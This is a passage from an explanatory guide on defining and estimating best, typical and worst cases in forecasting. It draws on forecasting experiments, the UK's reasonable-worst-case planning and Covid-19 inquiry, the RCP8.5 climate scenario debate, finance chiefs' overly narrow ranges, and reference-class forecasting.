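The extra error seems to have come from giving too much weight to the most recent week. People who forecast from a chart usually do this, and these students did it even without scenarios. For the products with steadier demand, a random rise to 20 units above average in the last week should have had almost no effect on forecasts. It raised them by about 21 units in the group with charts only and by about 30 units in the groups with scenarios (1.06 and 1.52 units for each unit above average).

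Goodwin and colleagues think that the students picked the scenario that agreed with the last movement on the chart and discounted the other one. If demand had just dropped, the supplier dispute seemed to explain the drop, so the students took a random dip for the start of a decline. The researchers inferred this from the pattern of forecasts, since nobody measured which scenario the students were paying attention to. It does explain why the two scenarios didn't offset each other in individual forecasts. Forecasts were too high for some products and too low for others, so average bias was no different between the groups even though individual forecasts were worse.

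The best and worst cases also didn't make anyone less overconfident. The experimenters used each student's stated chance of being within 5% to work out how variable the student thought demand was. For example, a student who forecasts 140 units and is 80% sure of being within 5% is 80% sure that demand will be between 133 and 147. The middle 80% of a bell curve spans 2.56 standard deviations, so the implied standard deviation is 14 ÷ 2.56, or about 5.5 units. The true figure was 12.5 units for the steadier products and 25 for the more erratic ones. All three groups implied about 5 or 6 units for both kinds, so they hardly noticed that some products were twice as variable as others.

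Worse forecasts led to worse production decisions. With the students' orders, average sales would have been 665 units in the group with only charts, 628 in the group with mild scenarios and 643 in the group with strong scenarios. Making 125 of each product would have sold 696. When the researchers replaced the students' forecasts with the software's but kept each student's adjustment for safety stock, the groups no longer differed significantly. The students who had scenarios agreed that they were useful for constructing forecasts, rating them 4.38 and 4.25 out of 5, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed that the scenarios made decisions worse.

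The test was unfair to scenarios in one way. Demand was random, so the stories contained no information and any reaction to them counted as an error. News of a real supplier dispute contains useful information, and a forecaster would be wrong to ignore it. The results therefore apply best to scenarios that an analyst adds to remind people that things could go either way.

According to Goodwin and colleagues, an earlier study by Schnaars and Topol (1987) found that people who received past sales along with optimistic, pessimistic and "middle ground" scenarios became more confident in their point forecasts but not more accurate. Goodwin and colleagues left the middle scenario out of their own experiment to direct attention to the extremes. With three scenarios, readers may settle on the middle one and forget the other two. Taylor had this worry about the Bank of England's three inflation paths.

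### How one scenario changes the reading of the other

*Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments in which participants forecast product demand and a stock market index, assuming that a given scenario came true. Those who had also seen the opposite scenario gave higher forecasts for a best case and lower forecasts for a worst case, and were more confident in them. The opposite scenario should have made no difference, because it describes a different future. For example, a planner who asks what a supplier's failure would cost should get the same answer whether or not the page also includes a best case.

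This is a contrast effect, like a grey square looking darker on a white background. For the work package, an engineer who considers the supplier's failure by itself might put the cost at $15 million. If she considers it alongside the best case, she might say $17 million and feel more confident, though she has learned nothing new about the supplier.

The extra width might happen to help, since experts' ranges are usually too narrow. But it depends on the layout of the form, not the project, so there is no reason to expect it to be the right amount. Two departments that use different forms could report different worst cases for the same risk.

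Another option is to give the two scenarios to different people. Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin (2020), in *Judgmental adjustments and scenario use*, describe an experiment in which 118 people each received past demand, a computer's forecast and one scenario, either good or bad. They then formed pairs, one person with a good scenario and one with a bad one, and agreed on joint forecasts. Working alone, people responded both to the scenario's direction and to how strongly it was worded. In the pairs, the effect of a strongly worded optimistic scenario depended on how strongly the partner's pessimistic one was worded. Wording therefore still mattered after discussion, and a team that argues from two scenarios may partly be comparing how strongly each is worded.

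### Judging the bad outcome by its size

How much an executive spends on protection against the worst case should depend on both how bad it is and how likely it is. March and Shapira (1987), in *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, reviewed studies of how managers think about risk and concluded that managers are "quite insensitive" to probability estimates. Managers respond more to the size of a possible loss and to whether an outcome would miss an important performance target. Shapira's later book *Risk Taking*, which includes a survey of 700 managers, reports that executives create scenarios rather than estimate the probabilities that rational choice theory calls for.

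For the work package, the supplier's failure would raise the average cost by about $5.3 million. Removing that risk is worth about $1.1 million on average if the chance of failure is 20%, but only about $0.1 million if it is 2%. A manager who looks only at the $5.3 million would pay the same for a backup supplier in both cases, or might reject it in both if she could absorb the loss and still meet her target.

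This is consistent with the students ignoring their worst cases, because they too were insensitive to likelihood. Making a bad tax story more plausible did not significantly change their predictions. Whether someone dismisses a worst case or fixates on it seems to depend more on whose project it is and which target it threatens than on the odds. Most written scenarios come without a probability, which makes it easier to keep overlooking likelihood. But managers who are insensitive to probabilities may not make much use of them even when they get them. March and Shapira described how managers behave and did not test ways to present the odds.

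### When scenarios help

Thinking about alternative futures has made people less overconfident in some experiments and more confident in others. Newby-Clark and colleagues noticed that these studies differed in who wrote the scenarios. Participants had written their own in the studies where confidence fell, including one by Griffin, Dunning and Ross and one by Schoemaker, while researchers had supplied them in the studies where confidence rose, including Schnaars and Topol's. People may find their own scenarios more plausible and relevant.

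The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from comparing studies with different tasks, not from one experiment that varied who wrote the scenarios. Results on the related technique of listing reasons are inconsistent. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in one experiment that people who wrote reasons for and against their answer became less overconfident, but did not find this effect in the next. Writing reasons against the answer reduced overconfidence more than writing reasons for it, probably because people had already thought of the reasons in favour.

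People can also become less confident in a forecast without making their best guess more accurate. Someone who expects to finish on the 10th, give or take two days, may be persuaded to say give or take five. That is an improvement, but if the true date is likely to be the 20th, the plan built around the 10th is still wrong. The students in Newby-Clark and colleagues' research wrote all their own scenarios and still did not change their best guess. The two sets of findings are compatible if writing a scenario widens the range people give without shifting its centre.

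One exercise did shift people's central estimate. Buehler and colleagues asked 123 students to predict when they would finish a computer assignment due in one or two weeks. Some first recalled how far before the deadline they usually finished such work. Others recalled this, then worked out the date they would finish if they behaved as usual and wrote a plausible story, based on their past experience, of how that would happen.

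| Preparation | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% |
| Recalled past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% |
| Recalled past work and linked it to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% |

These students had just reported that they typically finished about a day before a deadline, but remembering this was not enough to remove their optimism. The optimism disappeared only when they connected their record to the task in front of them. As with the thesis students, the typical size of the error did not shrink, and some predictions were now too late instead of too early. The story itself could have removed the optimism in that study, but Newby-Clark and colleagues' later experiments make this less likely, because people in those experiments wrote pessimistic stories without referring to their record and stayed optimistic.

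In all of these studies, students worked on individual tasks, mostly with deadlines. A team that has to defend its budget every quarter may behave differently, and companies such as Shell use scenario exercises far more elaborate than writing a paragraph in a psychology laboratory.

Scenarios seem most likely to help when people base them on the results of earlier projects, or when they contain news that past figures don't yet reflect. They seem most likely to do harm when an analyst presents a best case and a worst case for balance, then asks for a single number. In the demand experiment, the scenarios did harm by making the central forecast worse, so a sensible precaution is to settle that figure from past data before anyone reads them. The board can then use the supplier-bankruptcy scenario to decide whether to line up a second supplier, without letting it change the cost estimate that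 assumes the first one survives.

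## Deciding what each case will mean

"Worst case" has no fixed meaning, so an analyst has to define it before calculating anything. It can be a percentile, the result of a named set of conditions, or the most severe outcome that experts find plausible. Changing the definition later usually means redoing the work.

### Three ways to define a case

Each of the three definitions gives a different worst case for the $10 million work package. The chances below again assume that the supplier has a 20% chance of failing and that failure would raise every figure by half.

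| Definition of the worst case | Cost ($ million) | Chance of a higher cost |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile: the P90 if the supplier survives | 16 | 17% |
| Conditions: the median if the supplier fails | 15 | 21% |
| Plausibility limit: the supplier fails and the cost reaches the P90 for that situation | 24 | 3% |

The case that includes only a bankruptcy has the lowest figure because it describes a typical outcome if a bankruptcy happens, rather than a bad outcome under ordinary conditions. If one department reports a worst case of $15 million and another reports $16 million, a board can't tell which project is riskier without knowing how each department chose its figure.

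A percentile comes with a probability, so a board can compare projects and later check whether about nine in ten cost less than their P90 estimates. Percentiles work well for ordinary budgets with data from many past projects, but badly for rare events, where there is little data to calculate them from. They can also hide an important assumption, such as that the supplier will stay in business.

Some industries also count percentiles in the other direction. In oil and gas, P90 is the low estimate of a reserve, the quantity that a company has a 90% chance of matching or exceeding. Wind-farm developers use P90 the same way for annual output. A board member from either industry could read "P90: $16 million" as a 90% chance of spending more than that. Writing "10% chance of costing more" next to the figure prevents the mistake.

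Defining a case by its conditions gives the board something to watch for, even when nobody can estimate a probability. But "the supplier fails" doesn't determine the cost. The $15 million is only a median, and if the supplier fails, there is a one in ten chance of spending more than $24 million. Conditions also go out of date, as they did for the US pandemic modellers when unexpected variants arrived.

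A plausibility limit suits emergencies that are too rare for reliable statistics but too serious to ignore. Experts choose a severe but believable outcome, and planners prepare for it. However, "plausible" has no agreed probability, so one expert may choose a bankruptcy while another chooses a bankruptcy during a steel shortage. Readers then have to guess how likely the outcome is, and the UK's experience shows that they can guess too high or too low.

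### The UK's reasonable worst case

The UK government limits worst cases to plausible ones in its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) defines a reasonable worst case as "the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes". In older instructions, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the government asked departments for a "challenging yet plausible" version of each risk. The aim is to prepare for more than the most likely outcome without spending money on every imaginable disaster.

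Officials also estimate how likely each scenario is to happen at least once, and score it from 1 to 5. For accidents and natural hazards the period is five years. For attacks it is two years, because threats of that kind change faster. Both go on the same chart, although the same score implies different annual chances:

| Score | Chance over the whole period | Hazards: chance per year | Attacks: chance per year |
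|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 5.6% | Over 13.4% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1.0–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 0.04% | Under 0.1% |

The annual figures assume that the chance is the same every year.

The 2026 scenario for a future pandemic has up to half the population falling ill, with a likelihood of 5–25%. The guide rates that likelihood "High", but the table that puts scores into words in the *National Risk Register* (UK government, 2025) labels 5–25% "highly unlikely". The same phrase describes what a reasonable worst case leaves out. The two uses can be reconciled if the excluded extremes are unlikely versions of a pandemic, rather than pandemics in general. Still, a hospital manager would have trouble telling from these words how severe a pandemic has to be before planners exclude it.

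Officials have also used a numerical cut-off to decide which risks to include in their assessments. Hallett (2024), who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, explains in its first report, *Module 1*, that the 2014 and 2016 assessments excluded risks with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring in five years. In 2019 the limit was 1 in 100,000 over one to two years. A mild pandemic and a catastrophic one could both be likely enough to include, so a department can't use the cut-off to choose between them when setting its scenario.

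Decision-makers can also easily attach a probability to the wrong event. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, a briefing note put the reasonable worst case for a flu pandemic at 750,000 deaths and the chance of a flu pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. The 3% is the chance of any flu pandemic, mild or severe. None of those three came close to killing 750,000 people in Britain, and even the deadliest, in 1918, killed about 228,000 in a smaller population. A minister who took 3% as the yearly chance of 750,000 deaths would have greatly overestimated the risk.

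For a quantity that can take many values, the useful probability is the chance of reaching a given level *or worse*. The chance that "up to half" the population will fall ill includes mild pandemics, so it is little help in judging how likely a severe one is.

### The 2009 and 2020 pandemics

In July 2009, during the swine flu pandemic, UK officials published a worst case of 65,000 deaths. They cut it to 19,000 in September and to 1,000 in October, and in the end 457 people died. Nobody knew in July how deadly the virus was, so the early figure wasn't necessarily a mistake. But anyone who took 65,000 as a forecast would conclude that the government's scientists were wrong by a factor of more than a hundred.

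Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response in 2010, recorded unease that people could mistake a reasonable worst case for a prediction. The government now states in both the 2025 register and the *Health Security Risk Assessment* (UK government, 2025), which covers health hazards in more detail, that these scenarios are not predictions of what is most likely to happen. This disclaimer addresses that misreading, but it may lead people to assume that the scenarios will not happen.

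Something like that may have happened in 2020. In her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, the chair, Heather Hallett, said the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all knew that, in the reasonable worst case, the virus would infect as many as 80% of people and kill a very large number of them. She nevertheless found that all four had seriously failed to appreciate the level of risk, and she called February 2020 "a lost month". Boris Johnson, then prime minister, told the inquiry that he should have realised the danger sooner.

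Ministers had the figure but did not treat it as a description of what could soon happen. It is harder to say how much the label contributed. They may have heard "worst case" as "remote", or trusted the widespread belief that the UK was among the best-prepared countries in the world. Or they may have seen no way to change the number, because planners had concentrated on coping with illness and death and given little thought to preventing the spread. Better wording would also not have fixed the inadequate testing and tracing system, which limited how urgently ministers could act.

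Part of the problem was probably that the scenario was still called a "reasonable worst case" after it had become more likely. Planners write a reasonable worst case in normal times, when its chance is at most a few per cent a year. By February 2020 a new virus was already spreading between countries, so the chance must have been far higher. A minister needed to hear that the scenario was no longer just a planning exercise but a realistic possibility, and how likely scientists now thought it was.

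Also, the 80% was the share of people who would be infected, while the 50% in the older flu scenario was the share who would become ill. The two would agree if 62.5% of infected people developed symptoms. Someone comparing the headline figures could easily think the scenario had become much worse, when only the measure had changed. Confusion about pandemic scenarios continued through the year, including over a chart at a televised briefing that October.

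### Moving away from a single worst case

Hallett's main objection was that the government relied on too few scenarios. Before Covid-19, the national assessments contained two for human infectious disease. One was pandemic flu, and the other was an outbreak of a new disease other than flu, modelled on SARS, a coronavirus that spread to several countries in 2002–03 before health authorities contained it.

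| Assessment | Deaths in the flu scenario | Deaths in the other scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The flu scenarios all assume that half the population falls ill and about 2.5% of those people die. The other scenario involves only a few thousand patients. There was nothing in between, and nothing for a new coronavirus that could spread as widely as flu. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, about a thousand times the non-flu figure for 2019 and roughly a quarter of the flu figure. (The comparison with flu is imperfect because lockdowns and vaccines reduced the Covid-19 deaths, whereas the flu scenario had half the population falling ill.)

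Hallett considered a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable, even if nobody could have predicted when it would come, because two other coronaviruses, SARS and then MERS, had already caused outbreaks. She therefore disagreed with the witnesses and government departments that described Covid-19 as a "black swan", an event beyond reasonable expectation.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, made the main argument against developing many pandemic scenarios. She argued that nobody can plan for everything and that her staff lacked the capacity to develop so many. She favoured using good risk assessment to identify general capabilities that the country could adapt quickly in an emergency. That is a sensible reason to limit the number of scenarios, but a weak reason to have none for a pandemic other than flu. A separate scenario is worth the effort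 when it calls for different preparations. A disease that officials can contain by tracing contacts calls for very different preparations from one they expect to spread through half the country.

The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the assessment in 2021, recommended a range of scenarios for each risk. It also advised against setting priorities mainly by likelihood, which is hard to estimate with confidence for every risk. Hallett agreed that likelihood should carry less weight. That makes sense when an unlikely event would be disastrous and preparing for it is affordable. But a government with a limited budget still has to choose which disasters to prepare for, and it would be odd to spend as much on one that might happen once in 10,000 years as on an equally bad one that might happen once in 50.

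The third recommendation in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* is that all four governments stop relying on single reasonable worst cases and assess a wider range of scenarios, including how to prevent an emergency as well as how to cope with it. The UK government (2025) agreed that planning should not rest on one scenario and pointed out that its guidance already required departments to consider several. But it kept the reasonable worst case as the benchmark for building general emergency capabilities.

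In July 2025 the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) promised a review of the method and a pilot of an approach that considers the country's ability to respond to a broader range of scenarios. The *National Risk Register 2026* (UK government, 2026), published a year later, has 95 entries and still gives one reasonable worst case for each risk. According to *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), the review is considering multiple scenarios, and changes will follow from 2027.

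The pandemic entry has still improved. Planning now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread, and the guide warns that the share of people who fall ill could be higher or lower than 50%. This shows that the reasonable worst case is not an upper limit, but a hospital still can't tell from it how likely the higher figures are.

### RCP8.5, a high-end scenario that became normal

Climate researchers had the opposite problem with a scenario called RCP8.5. The letters stand for "representative concentration pathway", and the number is the extra warming effect of greenhouse gases and other human influences in 2100, in watts per square metre. *RCP 8.5* (Riahi and colleagues, 2011) described a future with high population growth, slow income growth, modest technical progress and no climate policy. It had the highest emissions of the four pathways climate modellers adopted as a common set.

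Many later studies presented RCP8.5 as "business as usual", meaning what would happen if governments did nothing new. This was partly because the other three pathways in the set came from model runs in which governments limited emissions, so researchers who wanted to show a world without climate policy had only the most extreme pathway to use. Riahi and colleagues had also called it "business as usual", though they made clear that it was at the high end.

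Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, argued that the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 was becoming less likely. It required coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100, which exceeds some estimates of how much coal can be extracted. They expected existing policies to lead to about 3°C of warming by the end of the century, compared with nearly 5°C under RCP8.5. They wanted scientists to keep the scenario but label it as an unlikely worst case and study more plausible futures alongside it.

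Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) disagreed in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of RCP8.5, and that RCP8.5 was the best match for expected emissions up to 2050. Total emissions are a sensible measure because warming depends mostly on how much carbon dioxide has built up. But the match up to 2020 is weak evidence about 2100, since the pathways had barely begun to separate by then. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match up to 2050 depended on emissions from land use, and that emissions from fossil fuels were heading well below RCP8.5.

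Their view on likelihood has largely prevailed. In its 2021 report, the IPCC considered such high emissions unlikely given changes in the energy sector. Van Vuuren and colleagues designed new scenarios for CMIP7, the next international round of climate modelling, the highest of which has lower emissions than RCP8.5. They judge emissions as high as RCP8.5's implausible, given cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emissions. RCP8.5 will still appear in planning documents for years because many studies of floods, crops and heat used it.

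The dispute also reached US law in May 2025, when President Trump's executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* criticised federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 and noted that presenting it as a likely outcome is misleading. Hausfather and Peters make the same point, but the order goes further and tells agencies to rely on "highly unlikely" and overly precautionary scenarios only where the law requires it or the scenarios are otherwise relevant to the decision.

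The order doesn't define "highly unlikely", and its effect depends heavily on the probability chosen. An agency that used the British table could set aside anything with a chance below 25%, including a pandemic. An engineer designing a sea wall often needs to consider an unlikely flood, so agencies would have to rely heavily on the exception for pertinent scenarios. Planners should correct a bad label but keep examining severe outcomes, which they can also explore through written storylines that don't depend on any one emissions pathway.

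### Whether scenarios should have probabilities

RCP8.5 came with no estimate of how likely it was. This followed a practice that climate scientists had already argued about in 2001, after the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (Nakicenovic et al., 2000) presented 40 scenarios as equally sound and gave none of them a probability. Partly on the basis of those scenarios, the IPCC projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100.

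Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford, objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that policymakers could not judge such a range without knowing whether its upper end was a remote possibility or a substantial risk. He argued that if experts refused to estimate the odds, people who knew less would do it instead.

Two of the scenarios' creators, Grübler and Nakicenovic (2001), replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated experiments and measured frequencies, but the future of society happens only once and depends on human choices. They said that assigning probabilities to such scenarios would make expert opinion look more precise than it is and could lead people to dismiss the remaining uncertainty.

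Schneider was right that readers supply their own odds when they are given none. RCP8.5 came without a probability, and many people treated it as the expected future. The same can happen with a budget. Suppose a board sees one scenario in which the supplier survives, at an average cost of $10.7 million, and another in which it fails, at an average of $16 million. A member who gives them equal weight expects to spend about $13.4 million. If the chance of failure is actually 20%, the overall average is $11.8 million, and if it is 2%, the average is $10.8 million.

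Wigley and Raper (2001), in *Interpretation of high projections for global-mean warming*, explicitly assumed that all the emissions scenarios were equally likely and calculated a 90% chance of warming between 1.7 and 4.9°C. That is easier to use than a range without a probability, but equal weights are hard to defend. If an analyst adds a second version of the supplier's failure to the two budget scenarios, equal weighting raises the chance of failure from one half to two thirds, even though nobody has learned anything new about the supplier.

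The best argument for leaving probabilities off emissions scenarios is that emissions depend on people's choices. A government deciding whether to tax carbon is in the same position as the health minister deciding on vaccination, and odds on its own decision would not help it. But a town council planning a sea wall has almost no influence over global emissions, so a rough probability would be useful. Whether a scenario needs a probability can therefore depend on how much influence the reader has over the outcome.

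The argument about frequencies is weaker. People regularly estimate the chance of one-off events, such as a particular company going bankrupt, and we can check across many estimates whether events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Such checks are much harder for events decades away, because the estimate is no longer useful by the time anyone knows the outcome. An honest estimate for such an event might be "somewhere between 5% and 30%".

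Probabilities don't guarantee good decisions. The UK register included them, but ministers were still slow to act in 2020. March and Shapira found that managers often pay little attention to probabilities even when they have them. Still, leaving them out makes decisions harder for the people who would use them, so a sensible rule is to estimate probabilities for conditions the reader can't control but not for the reader's own choices.

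If nobody will estimate an event's probability, even roughly, the analyst can ask how likely the event would have to be to change the decision. Suppose a backup supplier costs $0.5 million and would avoid the whole $5.3 million average cost of a failure. On average, the backup supplier is worth paying for if the chance of failure is above about 9%. The board then only has to agree on whether the chance is higher or lower than that.

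### A template for defining the cases

Most of the misunderstandings above come from missing information. An analyst can prevent many of them by writing down, for every case, the quantity, the date, the conditions, the chance of a worse outcome, and what the figure leaves out.

Filling in the template for the pandemic scenario shows what information is missing. The quantity is the share of people who fall ill, not the share infected. The date is any time in the next five years. For the conditions, an earlier edition of the Cabinet Office's register assumed an unmitigated pandemic, in which neither people's own caution nor government action slows the spread, and gave a figure of up to 840,000 deaths. A minister who didn't know about that assumption could think those deaths were unavoidable. The guide gives the likelihood of the scenario but not the likelihood that a larger share of people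 would fall ill, so that entry would be blank.

For the work package, the completed template looks like this:

| Case | Quantity | Date | Conditions | Chance of something worse | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Total cost: $6.25 million | On completion | Supplier survives | 90% | Supplier failure, changes to the design |
| Typical (median) | Total cost: $10 million | On completion | Supplier survives | 50% | Supplier failure, changes to the design |
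| Worst | Total cost: $16 million | On completion | Supplier survives | 10% | Supplier failure, changes to the design |
| Supplier failure (median) | Total cost: $15 million | On completion | Supplier fails (20% chance) | 50% if it fails | Changes to the design, cost of delays to other work |

The best, typical and worst cases share the same conditions, so a reader can compare them directly. Supplier failure has its own row because it changes those conditions, and the 50% in that row applies only if the supplier fails. The analyst should record the date of the estimates and what news would change them. For example, if the supplier fails to pay its staff on time, the 20% estimate is out of date and the board needs a new one before it signs.

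## Working out the three numbers

The figures in a template like this one usually start as someone's judgement. An engineer estimates what a work package will probably cost and how low or high the cost could go, and a finance team adds up the estimates for the whole programme. People's ranges are usually too narrow, while adding up the best and worst cases of several packages tends to make the range for the total too wide. The two errors sometimes cancel out, but an analyst can't count on that.

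### Finance chiefs and the stock market

Researchers at Duke University have collected thousands of ranges from US finance chiefs in a quarterly survey. *Managerial Miscalibration*, by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, analysed the 40 surveys from June 2001 to March 2011. In each survey, finance chiefs gave the return they expected over the next year from the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They also gave a low return that they thought the market had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high return that they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. These are a P10 and a P90, so the actual return should have landed between them about 80% of the time.

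It did so only 36% of the time, over more than 13,300 forecasts. The finance chiefs' ranges were about a third as wide as the market's own history would suggest:

| One-year return | Average finance chief | Market record, 1950–2011 |
|---|---|---|
| P10 | −2.7% | −13.4% |
| Average | 5.8% | 8.4% |
| P90 | 11.8% | 28.8% |
| Distance from P10 to P90 | 14.5 points | 42.2 points |

The ranges held only 59% of the time even in the calm years from mid-2003 to late 2006, so the decade's rough stock market doesn't fully explain the misses. The 13,300 forecasts amount to far fewer independent tests, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same return, and one-year periods that start three months apart overlap. After allowing for the overlap, Ben-David and colleagues put the standard error of the overall hit rate at 7.8 points. The hit rate is still more than five standard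 errors below 80%.

Finance chiefs who gave narrow ranges for the stock market also gave narrow ranges for the returns on their own firms' projects, even though they don't control the market and may know their own companies much better. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the narrow ranges, because people's errors on a mental arithmetic puzzle in the survey were unrelated to how narrow their ranges were. Inoue, Kato and Yamasaki repeated the analysis with Japanese chief executives and also found a hit rate of 36%.

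In *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues (2020) studied whether finance chiefs who answered the survey repeatedly learned from their misses. They learned, but very slowly. After a miss, they widened their next range by about 2 points, when the typical range needed to be more than 25 points wider. By the ninth miss they had stopped widening their ranges, and those who started with the narrowest ranges adjusted the least. In the surveys from late 2011 onwards, the hit rate was only 24%.

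Across all the surveys, the finance chiefs' forecasts and the actual returns both averaged about 5%. A team whose central estimates are right on average can therefore still give ranges that are far too narrow.

Forecasts of a firm's own sales are closer to the budget problem. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, worked with a US payments company to survey 6,594 mostly small firms, and paid owners extra if they predicted their next three months of sales through the company to within 10%. Only 18% of the forecasts were that close, and the forecasts were 16% too high on average. Owners' answers implied about half the true variance. On a bell curve, an 80% range with half the proper variance would contain actual sales about 64% of the time, which is better than the finance chiefs managed. But that assumes the range is centred correctly, and many of the owners'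 ranges were not.

### Why the ranges are too narrow

Asking an expert doesn't necessarily make a range less overconfident. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego for 90% ranges about both the industry and the university. On the subject they knew, people gave ranges that were centred closer to the right answer but were also narrower, so they contained it about as often as their ranges on the other subject. An expert's range is still more useful than a novice's, because it is more precise and just as likely to contain the right answer.

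In *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation based on everyday quantities such as commuting times, house prices and temperatures. For example, they asked people how likely a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia was to have a commute of various lengths. People had a roughly accurate sense of how much such things vary, but they were unsure where the middle of the distribution was. They knew their knowledge was limited but not how much to widen their answers to allow for it, so they spread their probabilities too narrowly.

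The same thing can happen with a work package. Suppose an engineer estimates a median cost of $10 million and knows that the costs of similar packages vary around their median with a spread of 0.367. If she considers only that variation, her P90 will be $16 million. But if her median is itself a guess with a spread of 0.25, so that it could easily be a quarter too high or too low, the combined spread is √(0.367² + 0.25²), or 0.444, and the P90 should be about $17.7 million.

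### Asking in a different way

An analyst can get somewhat wider ranges by asking for each end separately. She asks for a cost that the package has a one-in-ten chance of staying below, and then for a cost that it has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding, instead of asking for a single range with an 80% chance of containing the cost. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, Soll and Klayman (2004) found that people's ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. In one of their experiments, ranges contained the true answer 39% of the time when people gave the whole range at once, and 57% when they gave the two ends separately. They suggested that answering two questions makes people search their memories twice and find more varied evidence.

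Teigen and Jørgensen asked some people for only the low end of a range and others for only the high end. Combined, the two groups' answers made a wider range than people gave when they supplied both ends. An analyst with two engineers could easily do the same.

Asking for each end of the range separately is worthwhile because it takes almost no extra effort, but it is not enough. The finance chiefs were asked for each end separately in their survey, and the actual results still fell within their ranges only 36% of the time.

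Many guides also advise asking for the two ends of the range before the best estimate, because people who start with the best estimate may not move far enough away from it. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020) tested this in three experiments with 550 people, reported in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*. The order made no significant difference to how wide the ranges were or how often they contained the right answer. After the researchers rescaled the ranges to 80% confidence, the ranges contained the right answer between 62% and 67% of the time.

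A more detailed method is to divide the possible outcomes into bands and ask for the probability of each. An engineer might have to spread 100 points over costs below $5 million, from $5 million to $7.5 million, and so on. Haran and colleagues had earlier found that this produced wider ranges, which contained the actual outcome more often. In *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2023) suspected that people were putting a few points in every band because the form seemed to require it. In ten studies, they had people predict things such as football scores, then asked everyone the same question about their confidence in their best guess. Filling in the bands usually made people more confident, apparently because it reinforced what they already believed.

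This matters less to an analyst who only needs a range that contains the actual result than to one who hopes the exercise will make the engineer more cautious. But if the form causes the extra width, a form with more bands could produce a wider range for the same package.

An organisation that has kept its experts' past ranges can work out how much wider the new ones should be. On a bell curve, the middle 80% extends 1.28 standard deviations each way from the centre, and the middle 50% extends 0.67. If a team's 80% ranges have contained the outcome only half the time, they need to be about 1.9 times as wide (1.28 divided by 0.67). The same calculation gives 2.7 for the finance chiefs, which is close to the 2.9 found by dividing the market's historical range by theirs.

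For a lopsided cost, the correction should apply to ratios. Suppose the engineer gives a median of $10 million and a range from $8 million to $12.5 million, so each end differs from the median by a factor of 1.25. Raising 1.25 to the power of 1.9 gives about 1.53, so the corrected range runs from $6.5 million to $15.3 million.

### Starting from past projects

An analyst can also avoid asking for the ends at all and take them from the results of similar projects. Forecasters call this reference-class forecasting. For the work package, it has four steps:

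1. List the completed packages that resemble this one, including those that went badly and any that the organisation abandoned after spending money on them.
2. Divide each final cost by the estimate that the team made at the same stage.
3. Sort these ratios and read off the P10, median and P90.
4. Multiply the new estimate by each.

Suppose the department has 19 such packages. The second-lowest ratio is 0.72, the tenth is 1.15 and the eighteenth is 1.84. Multiplying these by the engineer's estimate of $8.7 million for the new package gives a P10, median and P90 of about $6.3 million, $10 million and $16 million. If the new package is no different from the others, its ratio is equally likely to fall in any of 20 places among the 19 past ratios. Two of those places are above the eighteenth ratio, so the new package has the 10% chance of exceeding that ratio that a P90 requires.

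Using the record corrects the middle of the range as well as its width. The engineer gave the single most likely cost, and the record shows that half of such packages cost at least 15% more than the estimate. The method also accounts for her uncertainty about the median, because the past estimates contained the same kind of error. *Planning 101*, a guide to planning techniques, adds that the record can show where earlier projects got stuck.

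The hard part is deciding which projects are similar. A strict definition may leave only four, which is too few to estimate a one-in-ten outcome, while a loose one includes projects with quite different risks. An engineer who thinks her project is unlike the others may be right, but the analyst should ask her for a specific difference and some evidence that it affects the cost.

Bloom and colleagues tested a simple version of the idea by showing randomly chosen business owners a dashboard of their own recent sales before they made their forecasts. The dashboard reduced both optimism and overconfidence, but the share of forecasts within 10% of actual sales rose by only about 2 percentage points. The improvement had disappeared by the next survey. Owners could have looked up the same figures in their accounts at any time, and the researchers calculated that doing so would have earned them about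 $500 an hour in accuracy rewards. This suggests that an organisation should print the past ratios on the estimating form, so that nobody has to remember to look for them.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

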